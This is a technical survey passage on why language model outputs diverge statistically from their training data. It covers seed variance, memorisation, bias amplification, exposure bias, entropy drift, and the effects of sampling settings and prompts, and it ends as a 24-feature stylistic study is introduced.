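Researchers rarely know the true distribution of natural language, but they can compare models trained on the same corpus with different random seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the Pythia family to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size usually had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but their individual answers agreed much less, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

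Two of the ten largest models had a sudden rise in loss during training and ended up less accurate than the others. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that their output distributions were also much further from those of the other runs. If a developer had trained only one model, using one of those seeds, that model's outputs would have been unusual for that corpus and training method.

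Runs can also become less alike while they are all getting closer to the data. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of Pythia models trained with five seeds at each size. Early in training, the runs became more similar as they all learned the overall frequencies of tokens. Between about step 256 and step 2,000, they began to use context and diverged sharply, although their loss kept falling. They then slowly converged again, with larger models converging faster. The smallest models finished about as far apart as they had started.

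Fehlauer and colleagues found that by the end of training, runs agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they agreed less than at the start of training. A mean such as the frequency of "the" should therefore vary little from seed to seed, while the frequency of a particular topic or name may vary much more.

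For some abilities, no training run produces a model that matches the average over seeds. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset part of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, to random values. They then retrained the model on mixtures of news articles and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, using 80 seeds for each mixture.

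When questions made up 5% of the data, most models scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. When questions made up more than 20%, all 80 models scored around or above 25%, the level of random guessing. At 10%, the models split into two groups, one near zero and the other at 25% or more. The mean over all seeds of a statistic such as "gives a valid answer" would lie between the groups, far from the mean of almost every individual model. The split also appeared in the log loss, so it is not just an effect of marking answers as right or wrong. Models three times as large did not split on the same mixture.

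Baherwani, Chen and colleagues found similar differences in Pythia models trained from scratch (*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, 2026). They showed each model a sequence that had begun to repeat and checked whether its most likely next token continued the repetition. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, depending on the seed. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned it, but at different points in training.

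Within a training run, the probability of the correct token rose abruptly. The jump coincided with changes in the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each earlier token influences the prediction. When the researchers copied the new patterns into a version of the model from just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. This suggests that the smaller models failed because they had not learned the right patterns, even though their training data was the same.

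Differences between training runs often don't show up in the loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens with eight random seeds. Loss on Wikipedia text was fairly stable across seeds, while accuracy on several benchmarks varied widely. Much of that variation remained when only the initial parameters changed and the data order stayed the same.

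Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied a larger set of 278 runs, but with tiny models trained on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The final losses all lay within a 5% band, but after the same further training on a new task, the models' best accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 7% to 50%.

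No single source of chance explained which runs did well. When Yang and Park combined the initial parameters of one run with the data order of another, a run's original score did not predict how its parameters or its data order would perform in the new combination. Models that match the training data closely can therefore behave very differently in contexts the data does not cover.

Most of these experiments use models far smaller than current commercial ones, because training a large model many times is too expensive. Larger models tended to agree more in the Pythia experiments and to acquire abilities more reliably. They may therefore vary less from run to run, but direct evidence at the largest sizes is scarce.

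### Why models miss rare text

Chance affects rare features most. Suppose a feature occurs in one document in a million and the corpus is a random sample of a million documents. The corpus has a 37% chance of not containing the feature and a 26% chance of containing it at least twice, so even a model that reproduced the corpus perfectly would probably get the true frequency wrong. A feature found in 5% of documents would typically appear in 4.98% to 5.02% of a sample that size.

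Errors on rare text also have very little effect on the loss. Suppose a passage occurs in one document in 10 million, but the model generates it in only one text in 10 billion. Correcting this error would reduce the average loss per document by about 0.0000006, whereas the total loss on a document of 1,000 tokens is usually well over a thousand. The parameters that affect the passage also affect much other text, and an improvement on that text can easily outweigh the correction.

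LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, measured such errors using an artificial language with known probabilities. The language was the output of a model they had trained on web text. They trained new models on a million sequences from this language and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones.

After about five passes through the data, a GPT-2 model gave the training sequences almost exactly their true probabilities. It still underestimated the probability of new sequences from the same language, and the error was larger for rarer sequences. Training on up to 30 million sequences reduced the error, but the improvement eventually levelled off.

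Some underestimation is inevitable, because the average shortfall in log probability is the KL divergence, which is zero only for a perfect model. Rare sequences may also tend to be longer, so errors add up over more tokens. LeBrun and colleagues found that their models gave too much probability to sequences they had damaged by randomly swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. Limited training had moved probability from rare but well-formed text to malformed text, so the mean of "contains a malformed sentence" would be higher in the output than in the data.

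Some patterns are hard to learn even when they are not rare. In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026) used an artificial language of the numbers from zero to two million, written in English words. They trained small models on numbers drawn from several known distributions, then compared what the models learned with those distributions. The models learned a uniform distribution well, with the KL divergence falling from 0.228 to 0.004. They also learned a distribution that rose and fell with the last digit, which is usually visible in the number's last word.

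The models failed when a number's probability depended on its remainder after dividing by 3. In the true distribution, about 62% of numbers left a remainder of 1, 33% left no remainder and 4% left a remainder of 2. The models spread their probability roughly evenly, so only about a third of their output would be numbers with a remainder of 1. Finding the remainder requires arithmetic on the whole number, so a reader could not see this pattern in the words themselves. The experiment shows that training can miss a common pattern, but its models had only 6.3 million parameters, and larger ones might learn this pattern.

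Ranga and colleagues also found that models gave too much probability to short numbers such as "one" and "one hundred" when every number should have been equally likely. These words occur very often as parts of longer numbers, such as "one hundred and five", and the models seem to have carried over some of that frequency to the short numbers when they stand alone. A text can therefore be too common in the output because pieces of it are common in the data.

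### Why repeated text is not repeated in proportion

If a passage occurs ten times as often as another in the training data, a perfect model would generate it ten times as often. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and searched it for exact copies of training passages, usually 100 characters long. On average, passages that occurred ten times in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often in the output as passages that occurred once.

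Even the repeated passages were generally less common in the models' output than in the training data, but passages that occurred once hardly ever appeared, so the balance shifted toward the repeated ones. Suppose a corpus contains one passage ten times and ten other passages once each. The repeated passage makes up the same share of the data as the other ten combined, but at the rates that Kandpal and colleagues found, it would appear in the output about 100 times as often as the other ten combined.

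Training adjusts the probability of each token, and small errors in these probabilities can produce a difference of this size because they multiply across a passage. A passage of 100 characters contains roughly 25 tokens, and the model has to generate all of them correctly. Raising each token's probability by an average of about 10% makes the whole passage ten times as likely, and an average increase of 32% makes it 1,000 times as likely.

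A model that rarely repeats a unique training passage may still preserve the passage's contribution to the mean of some features by generating many similar passages. For example, the fraction of outputs that contain a particular sentence about gardening can be far lower than in the training data, while the fraction that are about gardening is the same.

Kandpal and colleagues found that a model copied about 20 times less text from its training data when duplicates were removed before training. Doubling the number of passes through the data roughly tripled the rate at which the model generated training passages, whether or not those passages were repeated in the data.

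In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) controlled the number of copies directly. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into a large web corpus between 0 and 256 times each, then trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The models memorised a text better when it made up a larger share of the corpus, so the same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus.

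The timing of the copies also mattered. Wei and colleagues trained six more models, inserting the texts at different stages, and found that a model could forget texts that appeared only early in training. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reports that other researchers found the same in Pythia models, after early tests had suggested that order made no difference. Training therefore gives recent occurrences more weight than they have in the data mean, which counts every occurrence equally.

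### Bias amplification

Bias amplification means that a feature, often a stereotype, is more common in a model's output than in its training data. Researchers can measure it with an amplification ratio, the feature's frequency in the output divided by its frequency in the corpus. For "says red", the ratio is 1.33 in run A and 0.67 in run B, although the average of the two runs matches the corpus. Researchers therefore cannot tell from one model's ratio whether the training method or the random seed caused the amplification.

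Comparing several training runs does not always show how much the random seed affects a model's output. Van der Wal and colleagues measured gender bias in all their models and found that it varied considerably between seeds, but they suspected that the tests were too unreliable to show whether the models really differed.

Limited data can also cause systematic amplification. When a context is rare, a model's predictions often rely on what it learned from similar but more common contexts. Suppose red makes up 60% of the answers in a common context and 20% in a rare one, but the model gives red 50% in the rare one because it saw few examples. The overall mean barely changes because the context is rare, but within that context the amplification ratio is 2.5. If the rare context concerns a small group of people, the output describes them too much like the majority.

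*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that models usually amplify bias, because studies typically find larger effects in model output than in the training data or in the people who wrote it. For an assistant, however, much of the bias may come from post-training. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured bias in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after each stage of training. Its overall measure was 17.8% after pre-training and 51.5% after the final stage. These figures compare stages of training, so they do not show how much bias the original corpus contained.

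*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compared ClinicalBERT, a model trained on hospital notes, with the notes themselves. It found that 65.6% of the associations it detected between patient groups and descriptive words contradicted those in the notes. The paper's term for this, "amplification", is inaccurate because amplifying an association would exaggerate it, not contradict it. Developers built ClinicalBERT from a model already trained on other text, so some of the associations may come from that text.

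Amplification can build up when models train on the output of other models. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained language models on synthetic text using a dataset of short biographies. They found that social bias could increase before strong signs of model collapse, the severe loss of quality that can follow repeated training on generated text.

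Chance alone can make the output less varied with each generation. Suppose a model reproduces the proportions in ten colour documents, six of them red, and writes ten new answers, which the next model learns from in the same way. On average, the chance that two answers differ falls by a tenth with each generation. After ten generations, the average chance that two answers match has risen from 0.46 to 0.81. If the process continues long enough, every chain of models ends up with a single colour. Red still makes up 60% of the answers averaged over many chains, because 60% of the chains end up producing only red.

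## How errors build up as text is generated

Errors can also build up within a single text. During training, the model predicts each token from the real text before it, even if it gave the previous token a very low probability. During generation, the context contains tokens sampled from the model's earlier predictions, including any mistakes.

Researchers call training on real contexts teacher forcing, and they call the mismatch between this training and generation exposure bias. *SOAR* (2026) credits Bengio and colleagues with identifying the problem in 2015. They proposed scheduled sampling, which sometimes replaces real tokens with the model's own predictions during training, but this only partly reduces the mismatch.

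Because of the mismatch, a model can reproduce a word's frequency on training contexts but not in the text it generates. Suppose every document in a corpus alternates between red and blue, and a model predicts each word from the previous two. After "red blue" it assigns 98% to red and 2% to blue, and after "blue red" it assigns 98% to blue and 2% to red. The two contexts are equally common in the corpus, so the average predicted probability of blue is 50%, which equals its frequency. But "blue blue" never occurs in the corpus, so training does not correct the model's prediction in that context. If the model always follows two blues with a third, but goes back to alternating after two reds, then all the text it generates after two blues in a row will be blue.

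The 2% risk arises at about every second word, so the chance of getting stuck is about 1% per word. The chance of avoiding this for 100 words is about 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so about 63% of texts get stuck within 100 words. Averaged over all texts, blue makes up about two-thirds of the first 100 words instead of half.

Real models may recover from many mistakes, and some mistakes don't matter much. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a whole output as acceptable if it falls within a chosen tolerance of a reference text. For code, the tolerance could be a maximum number of failed tests.

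Exposure bias is hard to measure on natural text because nobody knows the true next-token probabilities after a passage that a model has garbled. Researchers can instead train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", whose probabilities they can compute in any context. *DistillLens* (2026) adds up the student's KL divergence from the teacher over text the student has written. It then subtracts the total expected on contexts written by the teacher, which leaves the part due to the student's own contexts.

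*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) made a similar comparison for a student model that handles images and text, using 1,000 examples with responses of more than 100 tokens. The gap between cumulative error on the student's own contexts and on real ones widened as responses got longer. This gap would widen even if the difference per token stayed constant, so the result does not show that each error made the next one worse.

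### How far the means can move apart

Braverman and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to limit the gap between the data mean and the output mean. If a statistic always lies between −B and B, then

|output mean − data mean| ≤ B √(2 KL)

Here KL is the divergence from the true distribution over whole texts to the model's. This divergence adds up over tokens. A model with an excess loss of only 0.001 nats per token (the nat is the unit of log loss calculated with natural logarithms) has a KL divergence of 1 nat over 1,000 tokens.

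For a statistic that is always 0 or 1, B is 1, and the formula allows an impossible gap of 1.41 at 1 nat, so it says nothing. Subtracting ½ from the statistic leaves the gap unchanged but reduces B to ½, which gives a tighter limit:

| Length of text | KL at 0.001 nats per token | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.01 | 7 percentage points |
| 100 tokens | 0.1 | 22 percentage points |
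| 1,000 tokens | 1 | 71 percentage points |
| 2,000 tokens | 2 | 100 percentage points |

Large gaps are possible at these values. With a KL divergence of 1 nat, a feature found in 5% of real texts could appear in 71% of the model's texts, or in almost none.

Braverman and colleagues give an example of a model that follows the true distribution, except that at each of a text's T tokens it has a 1/T chance of switching permanently to random words. If T is 1,000, its excess loss is about 0.001 nats per token, or about 1 nat over the whole text, yet about 63% of its texts switch to random words before they end. The mean of "contains gibberish" is therefore 0 in the data and 0.63 in the output. This is almost exactly the largest gap possible with 1 nat of excess loss for a feature that never occurs in the data.

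Correcting this would lower the log loss by only about 1 nat per text, so training may leave the gap in place.

The bound does not cover statistics without a maximum, such as length, whose means can be much further off. Suppose real texts have a 1 in 500 chance of ending after each token, so their mean length is 500 tokens. A model matches this, but it also has a 1 in 1,000 chance per token of derailing, after which the chance of ending falls to 1 in 5,000. Only a third of its texts derail, but these are so long that they raise the overall mean to about 2,000 tokens.

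Whether errors grow in this way depends partly on what the model can represent. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) cites a result that training with log loss can avoid the growth entirely if the model can represent the true distribution. If it cannot, errors can grow even in simple cases. The paper proves that other training methods could prevent this in principle, but that no efficient algorithm can reduce the growth beyond a certain limit.

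### Rising entropy in base models

Braverman and colleagues tested real models for this kind of drift by measuring entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next word. They reported it as perplexity, the exponential of the entropy or log loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a perplexity of 23.7 on real text and 61.2 by the 700th word of its own text. The researchers used several *New York Times* articles as the real text because OpenAI had not published the training data. Three other models of the period also became more uncertain as they generated text, and their perplexities rose from 58.3 to 93.1, from 29.8 to 49.4 and from 28.1 to 34.7.

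Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the test on much larger models. They call a model entropy calibrated if its entropy over the text it generates equals its log loss on human text. Both quantities are averages of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a text. The log loss is the average over human texts and the entropy is the average over the model's own texts, so the definition compares a data mean with an output mean.

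A perfect model is entropy calibrated, but a bad model can be too. In the colour corpus, a model that gives each colour a probability of one third has an entropy and a log loss of 1.099, so it is calibrated even though its distribution is wrong. A model that gives red 70%, blue 20% and green 10% has an entropy of 0.802 and a log loss of 0.927, so its entropy is too low.

Cao and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families, with about 0.4 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories from an online writing forum, and solutions to programming problems. Each model started from 128 tokens of human text, plus the writing prompt or programming problem if there was one, and generated up to 1,024 more tokens. The researchers used 5,000 examples from each dataset and sampled at temperature 1.

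On human text, the models' log loss stayed about the same or fell slightly at later positions. On the models' own text, entropy rose above the log loss, and the gap grew as they generated more tokens. A growing gap is better evidence of accumulating error than a constant one would be.

The researchers also inspected samples from a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. Passages with very high entropy were incoherent, and one consisted mostly of broken web code and stray symbols. Passages with very low entropy were repetitive or copied from the training data, and one was a long numbered list of tropical storms. Those in between read well. Passages with very high or very low entropy also scored lower on an automatic measure of similarity to human text.

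### Why larger models improve slowly

For prose, larger models drifted almost as much as smaller ones. Cao and colleagues fitted a power law in model size to the calibration error (the average gap between entropy and log loss per token). Across all the families, the exponent was about −0.05 for the two prose datasets and −0.3 for code. A tenfold increase in parameters therefore reduces the error by about 11% on prose and by half on code.

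They explain the difference with a simple model of rare tokens. In many kinds of text, token frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α. A smaller α means rare tokens make up more of the text. Suppose a model learns from m tokens and then generates text from the frequencies it has seen. If it generates a token that occurred only once in training, that one example is too little to learn what should follow, and the rest of the text goes wrong.

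The chance of derailing at each step is the share of the training data made up of tokens that occurred exactly once. For large m, this share is proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

More data gives the model more examples of each rare token it has seen, but also introduces new rare tokens. Eight times as much data halves the chance of derailing when α is 1.5, but halving it takes almost 900 times as much when α is 1.114. While the chance of derailing is still small, the expected entropy rises linearly with position, so the total excess entropy over a text grows roughly with the square of its length.

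| | Wikipedia | Stories | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured α | 0.918 | 1.114 | 1.5 |
| Exponent predicted from α | 0.089 | −0.10 | −0.33 |
| Exponent for Llama 2 and Pythia | about 0 | about 0 | about −0.2 |
| Exponent for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | about −0.13 | about −0.35 |

The prediction correctly separates code from prose, but three datasets are not enough to establish the relationship, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. The formula also assumes an unlimited vocabulary, which requires α to be greater than 1, so the positive exponent for Wikipedia should not be taken literally. Real models use context, so the explanation works for them only if ideas and phrases follow a power law similar to the one for single tokens.

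The newer families improved faster with size. Cao and colleagues suspect this is because the models' developers changed the training data, particularly by adding a midtraining stage with better and less varied text. They could not test this because Pythia is the only one of the four families with public training details.

### When entropy falls instead

Post-training can take a model from too much entropy to too little. Cao and colleagues found this in the largest Qwen2.5 models when they compared base models with instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Across the Qwen2.5 family, instruction tuning reduced entropy and increased log loss on human text, with larger effects in larger models. Lowering the temperature also reduced entropy and increased log loss, and similar temperatures calibrated models of different sizes.

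The pattern did not hold in every model family. Instruction tuning seemed to increase the calibration error of Llama 3 models, but the researchers suspect a problem with the software that splits text into tokens for those models.

Other studies have found that entropy falls during generation even in base models. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token. In both base and post-trained Llama models, it usually fell as the text got longer. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) generated 100 texts for each of 400 prompts in mathematics, coding, sentence completion and storytelling. In base models, longer texts had lower average entropy per token in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task. In instruction-tuned models, average entropy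 per token was steadier as length increased.

These results appear to contradict the finding that base models drift towards high entropy, but the sampling methods differed:

| Study | Tokens eligible at each step | Entropy of base models during generation |
|---|---|---|
| Braverman and colleagues | All | Rises |
| Cao and colleagues | All | Rises |
| Yang and colleagues | The most likely tokens, up to 90% of the probability | Usually falls |
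| Cheng and colleagues | The 100 most likely tokens | Falls |

Sampling only from likely tokens removes most of the rare tokens that are supposed to cause derailment. The model may instead drift towards predictable text, since each predictable passage makes the next one easier to predict. This would reconcile the results, but the difference could also come from the prompts. Cao and colleagues asked models to continue human writing, while the other two teams mostly gave them tasks. A direct test would track entropy as models generate text from the same prompts, with and without the restriction to likely tokens.

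Yang and colleagues also tested how models continue after unexpected text, by replacing the beginning of a model's text with random tokens. The branching factor jumped and then generally fell again, in both base and post-trained models. So under restricted sampling, a model can leave a high-entropy state, which it never does in the simple model of derailment. However, a lower branching factor doesn't show that the text became sensible again, because repetitive text also has low entropy.

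*The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) compared human and machine-written documents of similar length. The machine-written text became easier to compress as documents got longer, a sign of growing regularity, while the human text did not. A mean calculated from the first paragraph of each output may therefore differ from the same mean calculated from the tenth, even if the two would be equal in human writing.

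A model can have low entropy even when no errors have built up. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) measured models on real contexts, which contained none of the models' own mistakes. The entropy of Qwen3 was still systematically lower than its log loss, which means it was overconfident even before it generated anything.

### Correcting the drift without raising the loss

Lowering the temperature and restricting the eligible tokens both reduce entropy, but they also make some human text less likely under the model. Braverman and colleagues prove that this drawback is avoidable in principle. Their method tilts the model along the text's log probability by raising the probability of each whole text to the same power and rescaling the results. The best choice of power makes entropy equal log loss without raising log loss. But like other exact tilts of whole texts, this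 one requires a sum that is impractical to compute.

Cao and colleagues prove that a method without this sum can achieve nearly the same result. At each step, it replaces the model's probability p(v) for token v with a value proportional to

p(v)^(1+α) × exp[−α H(v)]

α is a fitted parameter, unrelated to the power-law exponent, and H(v) is the expected entropy of the rest of the text if the next token is v. With α at 0.1, if one token leads to 5 nats more future entropy than another, its probability relative to the other falls by a further 39%. A lower temperature penalises every unlikely token, but this method can avoid penalising an unusual word if predictable text would follow it.

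The method works backwards from the last position, choosing each α to minimise log loss on human text. The proof assumes that developers can train predictors of future entropy that are accurate on new text. If they can, small predictor errors lead to a small calibration error, and the log loss does not rise. The running time grows as a polynomial in the length of the text, but the method is impractical. It needs a separate predictor for each candidate token at each position, or 50 million predictors for 1,000 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000. Collecting the training data for each predictor requires generating many continuations.

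Looking fewer tokens ahead takes much less computation. Braverman and colleagues used the entropy of only the next prediction, which reduced the perplexity of long generations from a small, older model by almost 20. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, looked four tokens ahead and avoided most of the computation by ruling out candidates that could not be selected. In their tests, this method kept entropy much closer to the target than three common ways of restricting the eligible tokens did. The best setting raised entropy for some kinds of text and lowered it for others.

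Ahmed and Singh also prove that their correction makes the average lookahead entropy match its true value without raising the log loss. But the proof averages over contexts from real text, so the evidence that the correction works on contexts a model has generated comes from their experiments.

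## How sampling settings and prompts change the average

A model whose probabilities matched its training data exactly could still produce output whose means differ from the data's. Sampling software often changes the probabilities before drawing tokens, and a prompt limits the output to the kinds of text that might follow it.

### Temperature, cutoffs and greedy decoding

Write p(v) for the model's probability of token v. At temperature T, the software draws v with probability

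q(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ p(w)^(1/T)

where the sum covers every token w in the vocabulary. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling. In the colour corpus, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which rescale to 78%, 20% and 2%. Red was six times as likely as green and is now 36 times as likely.

Other settings impose a cutoff. They keep a set K of the most likely tokens, give every other token a probability of zero, and rescale:

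q(v) = p(v) / Σ p(w), summing over the tokens w in K

Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the fewest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's probability. Greedy decoding keeps only the most likely token, so it works like a majority vote among the training texts.

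| Setting | Red | Blue | Green | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cutoff | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.46 |
| Temperature 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 0.37 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 0.65 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0.56 |
| Top-p at 0.8 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0.56 |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

These settings also change the means of statistics that seem unrelated to likelihood. The most common colour has the shortest name, so a temperature of 0.5 reduces the mean answer length from 3.5 letters to 3.24.

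Researchers often combine several settings. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) used a temperature of 0.7, a top-k of 50 and a top-p of 0.92 to generate news paragraphs. In the colour corpus, a temperature of 0.7 alone would reduce green from 10% to 5%. A top-p of 0.92 alone would leave green at 10%, because red and blue make up only 90% and green is needed to reach 92%. If the software applies the temperature first, the combined share of red and blue rises to 95%, and top-p then removes green completely.

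### Why the most likely text can be untypical

Suppose each text in a corpus records 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely text is 100 heads in a row, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular text with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ texts with 60 heads, and only one with 100. About 97% of texts in the corpus would have between 50 and 70 heads, and even an enormous corpus would almost certainly not contain the one with 100 heads.

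With greedy decoding, a perfect model of this corpus would write 100 heads every time. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of heads on each toss is 69%, so a typical output has about 69 heads. Only about 4% of the texts in the corpus have 69 or more.

By a standard theorem, a long random text of independent tokens, such as coin tosses, almost always has an average log loss close to the entropy of the distribution. The entropy of this coin is 0.673 per toss, whereas the text with 100 heads has a log loss of 0.511 per toss. Mudumbai and Bell (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, argue that a similar rule holds for language models, where each prediction depends on the earlier tokens. In their version, the average log loss of a long generated text approaches the average entropy of the model's predictions during generation. A text made entirely of top choices has a lower average log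 loss than this average entropy, so it is not typical of what the model would write at temperature 1.

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, so it may not find the most likely text. Suppose 60% of texts begin with A and continue with one of ten equally common endings, while 40% begin with B and all end the same way. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a text that makes up 6% of the corpus, even though the B text makes up 40%. Temperature has a similar limitation because it also works on one token at a time. A temperature of 0.5 raises the share of texts that begin with A from 60% to 69%, whereas squaring and rescaling the probabilities of whole texts would raise the share that begin with B from 40% to 82%.

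### What sampling settings can and cannot restore

If a model's output is less varied than its data, a higher temperature can sometimes correct it. Suppose the data is 60% red, 30% blue and 10% green. A model that gives 78% red, 20% blue and 2% green at a temperature of 1 would roughly match the data at a temperature of 2. But no temperature can correct a model that gives 70% red, 20% blue and 10% green, because matching the data's ratio of red to blue requires a higher temperature, while matching its ratio of blue to green requires a lower one.

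Raising the temperature also makes nonsense more likely. Suppose a model of the colour corpus gives 0.1% of its probability to 50,000 meaningless tokens, divided equally among them. Each is extremely unlikely, and a higher temperature raises the probabilities of the least likely tokens by the largest factor. Together they make up 21% of the output at a temperature of 1.5 and 81% at 2.

A sampling cutoff that excludes low-probability tokens can bring some means closer to the data. For example, it could reduce the share of texts that contain gibberish to zero, the level in a clean corpus. But it would also remove rare words that belong in the text.

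Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, tested how well temperature and cutoffs can separate good but unlikely tokens from bad ones. They used 14 models and prompts with many acceptable answers, such as requests for a story or a joke. In one test, they chose a point in a model's answer, forced the model to continue with each of many candidate tokens, and let it complete the answer greedily. Another language model then judged each result. Its verdicts matched human annotators' verdicts about 81% of the time.

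Good and bad tokens were mixed far down the ranking. When a story began with "In", the token ranked 201st led to a good story set in "Obsidian City", and the one ranked 507th, which completed the word "Inebriated", also led to a good one. The token ranked 208th produced "Ineeded to write a story, so I did." A top-k of 50 would exclude all three, and any cutoff that included "Inebriated" would also include "Ineeded". Larger models ranked the tokens only slightly better.

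The losses from a cutoff multiply over the length of a text. If a cutoff discards a tenth of the acceptable continuations at each of 20 steps, only 12% of the acceptable texts remain possible. Banayeeanzade and colleagues consider the case where good and bad tokens are mixed at many steps. They prove that if a cutoff keeps nearly all the output acceptable, the share of acceptable texts it excludes approaches 100% as the number of such steps grows.

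Sometimes a model ranks valid tokens above invalid ones, but their probabilities are too uneven. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked to name a random US state, no standard cutoff made its answers both reliably valid and evenly spread over the states, at any temperature tested. A special cutoff, set using the number of valid tokens at each step but not which ones they were, achieved both goals perfectly, so the valid tokens must have been at the top of the ranking. On a harder task, generating random digits with a constraint on their sum, even this cutoff fell short.

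For open-ended prompts, the researchers also tried sampling the first two tokens of each answer only from tokens that the judge had approved. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference in meaning between answers was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best top-k setting and 0.25 for the best top-p setting. Scores varied by about 0.15 within each method, so the advantage over top-k is uncertain.

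These tests measure how varied a model's answers are, not how closely they match its training data. Banayeeanzade and colleagues treat all valid answers as equally desirable, so a model gets the full diversity score only if it gives each one the same probability. By their formula, a model that matched the colour corpus exactly would score 0.82 out of 1, because red is more common than green in that corpus. Likewise, a model that names California more often than Wyoming may be matching its corpus. That explanation is less plausible for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which nearly always answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when they asked it for a random city.

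### How a prompt selects a slice of the data

A corpus contains many kinds of document, and users do not ask for them in the same proportions. For each kind c, write D(c) for its share of the corpus, U(c) for its share of users' requests, and m(c) for the mean of some statistic among documents of that kind. If the model reproduces every kind perfectly, then

data mean = Σ D(c) m(c)

output mean = Σ U(c) m(c)

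Suppose 2% of the documents in a corpus are explanatory, half of these have headers, and no other documents do. Headers then appear in 1% of documents. If users ask only for explanations, a perfect model will put headers in 50% of its answers. The amplification ratio is 50, although every conditional probability is right. If only a tenth of requests are for explanations, headers appear in 5% of answers and the ratio is 5.

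Sampling settings can widen the gap between the training data's average and the model's average output. If 60% of explanatory documents had headers, and the first token of an answer determined whether it had them, greedy decoding would give every explanation headers.

Prompts can also affect style more than temperature does. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of texts from a varied corpus of British English and compared the models' continuations with the real ones on six dimensions of style, such as how narrative or abstract the writing was. Changing the temperature from 0 (which amounts to greedy decoding) to 1 made no systematic difference across the models.

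Changing the temperature can leave these measurements unchanged because they average over many contexts. Suppose red has a probability of 60% in half the contexts and 40% in the other half, and blue has the rest. Red makes up 50% of the data. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) always chooses red in the first half and blue in the second, so red also makes up 50% of the output. Temperature did matter for some models. GPT-3.5 Turbo in its text-completion mode was among the closest to human style at temperature 1 but second to last at temperature 0.

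The system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's text, had a much larger effect. Milička and colleagues normally used a short instruction to continue in the same style. When they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt from ChatGPT instead, its style ended up closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with the short prompt.

The wording of a request can also change how varied the answers are. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* that asking for many answers in one prompt produced a more varied set than asking for a single answer many times. When a model writes a list, the earlier answers are part of the context, and people rarely repeat items in a list. But greater variety does not bring the means closer to those of the data. If a model listed three different colours, each would make up a third of the answers, while red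 makes up 60% of the colour corpus.

### The 24-feature study

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* measured amplification ratios for 24 stylistic features, including punctuation, stock phrases, lists and headers. It generated 1,000 outputs from each of 13 models at a temperature of 0.7, using 15 prompts such as "Analyze the key factors contributing to climate change and potential solutions." It compared the OLMo models' outputs with a sample of Dolma, an open corpus, and the other models' outputs with a sample of the Pile.

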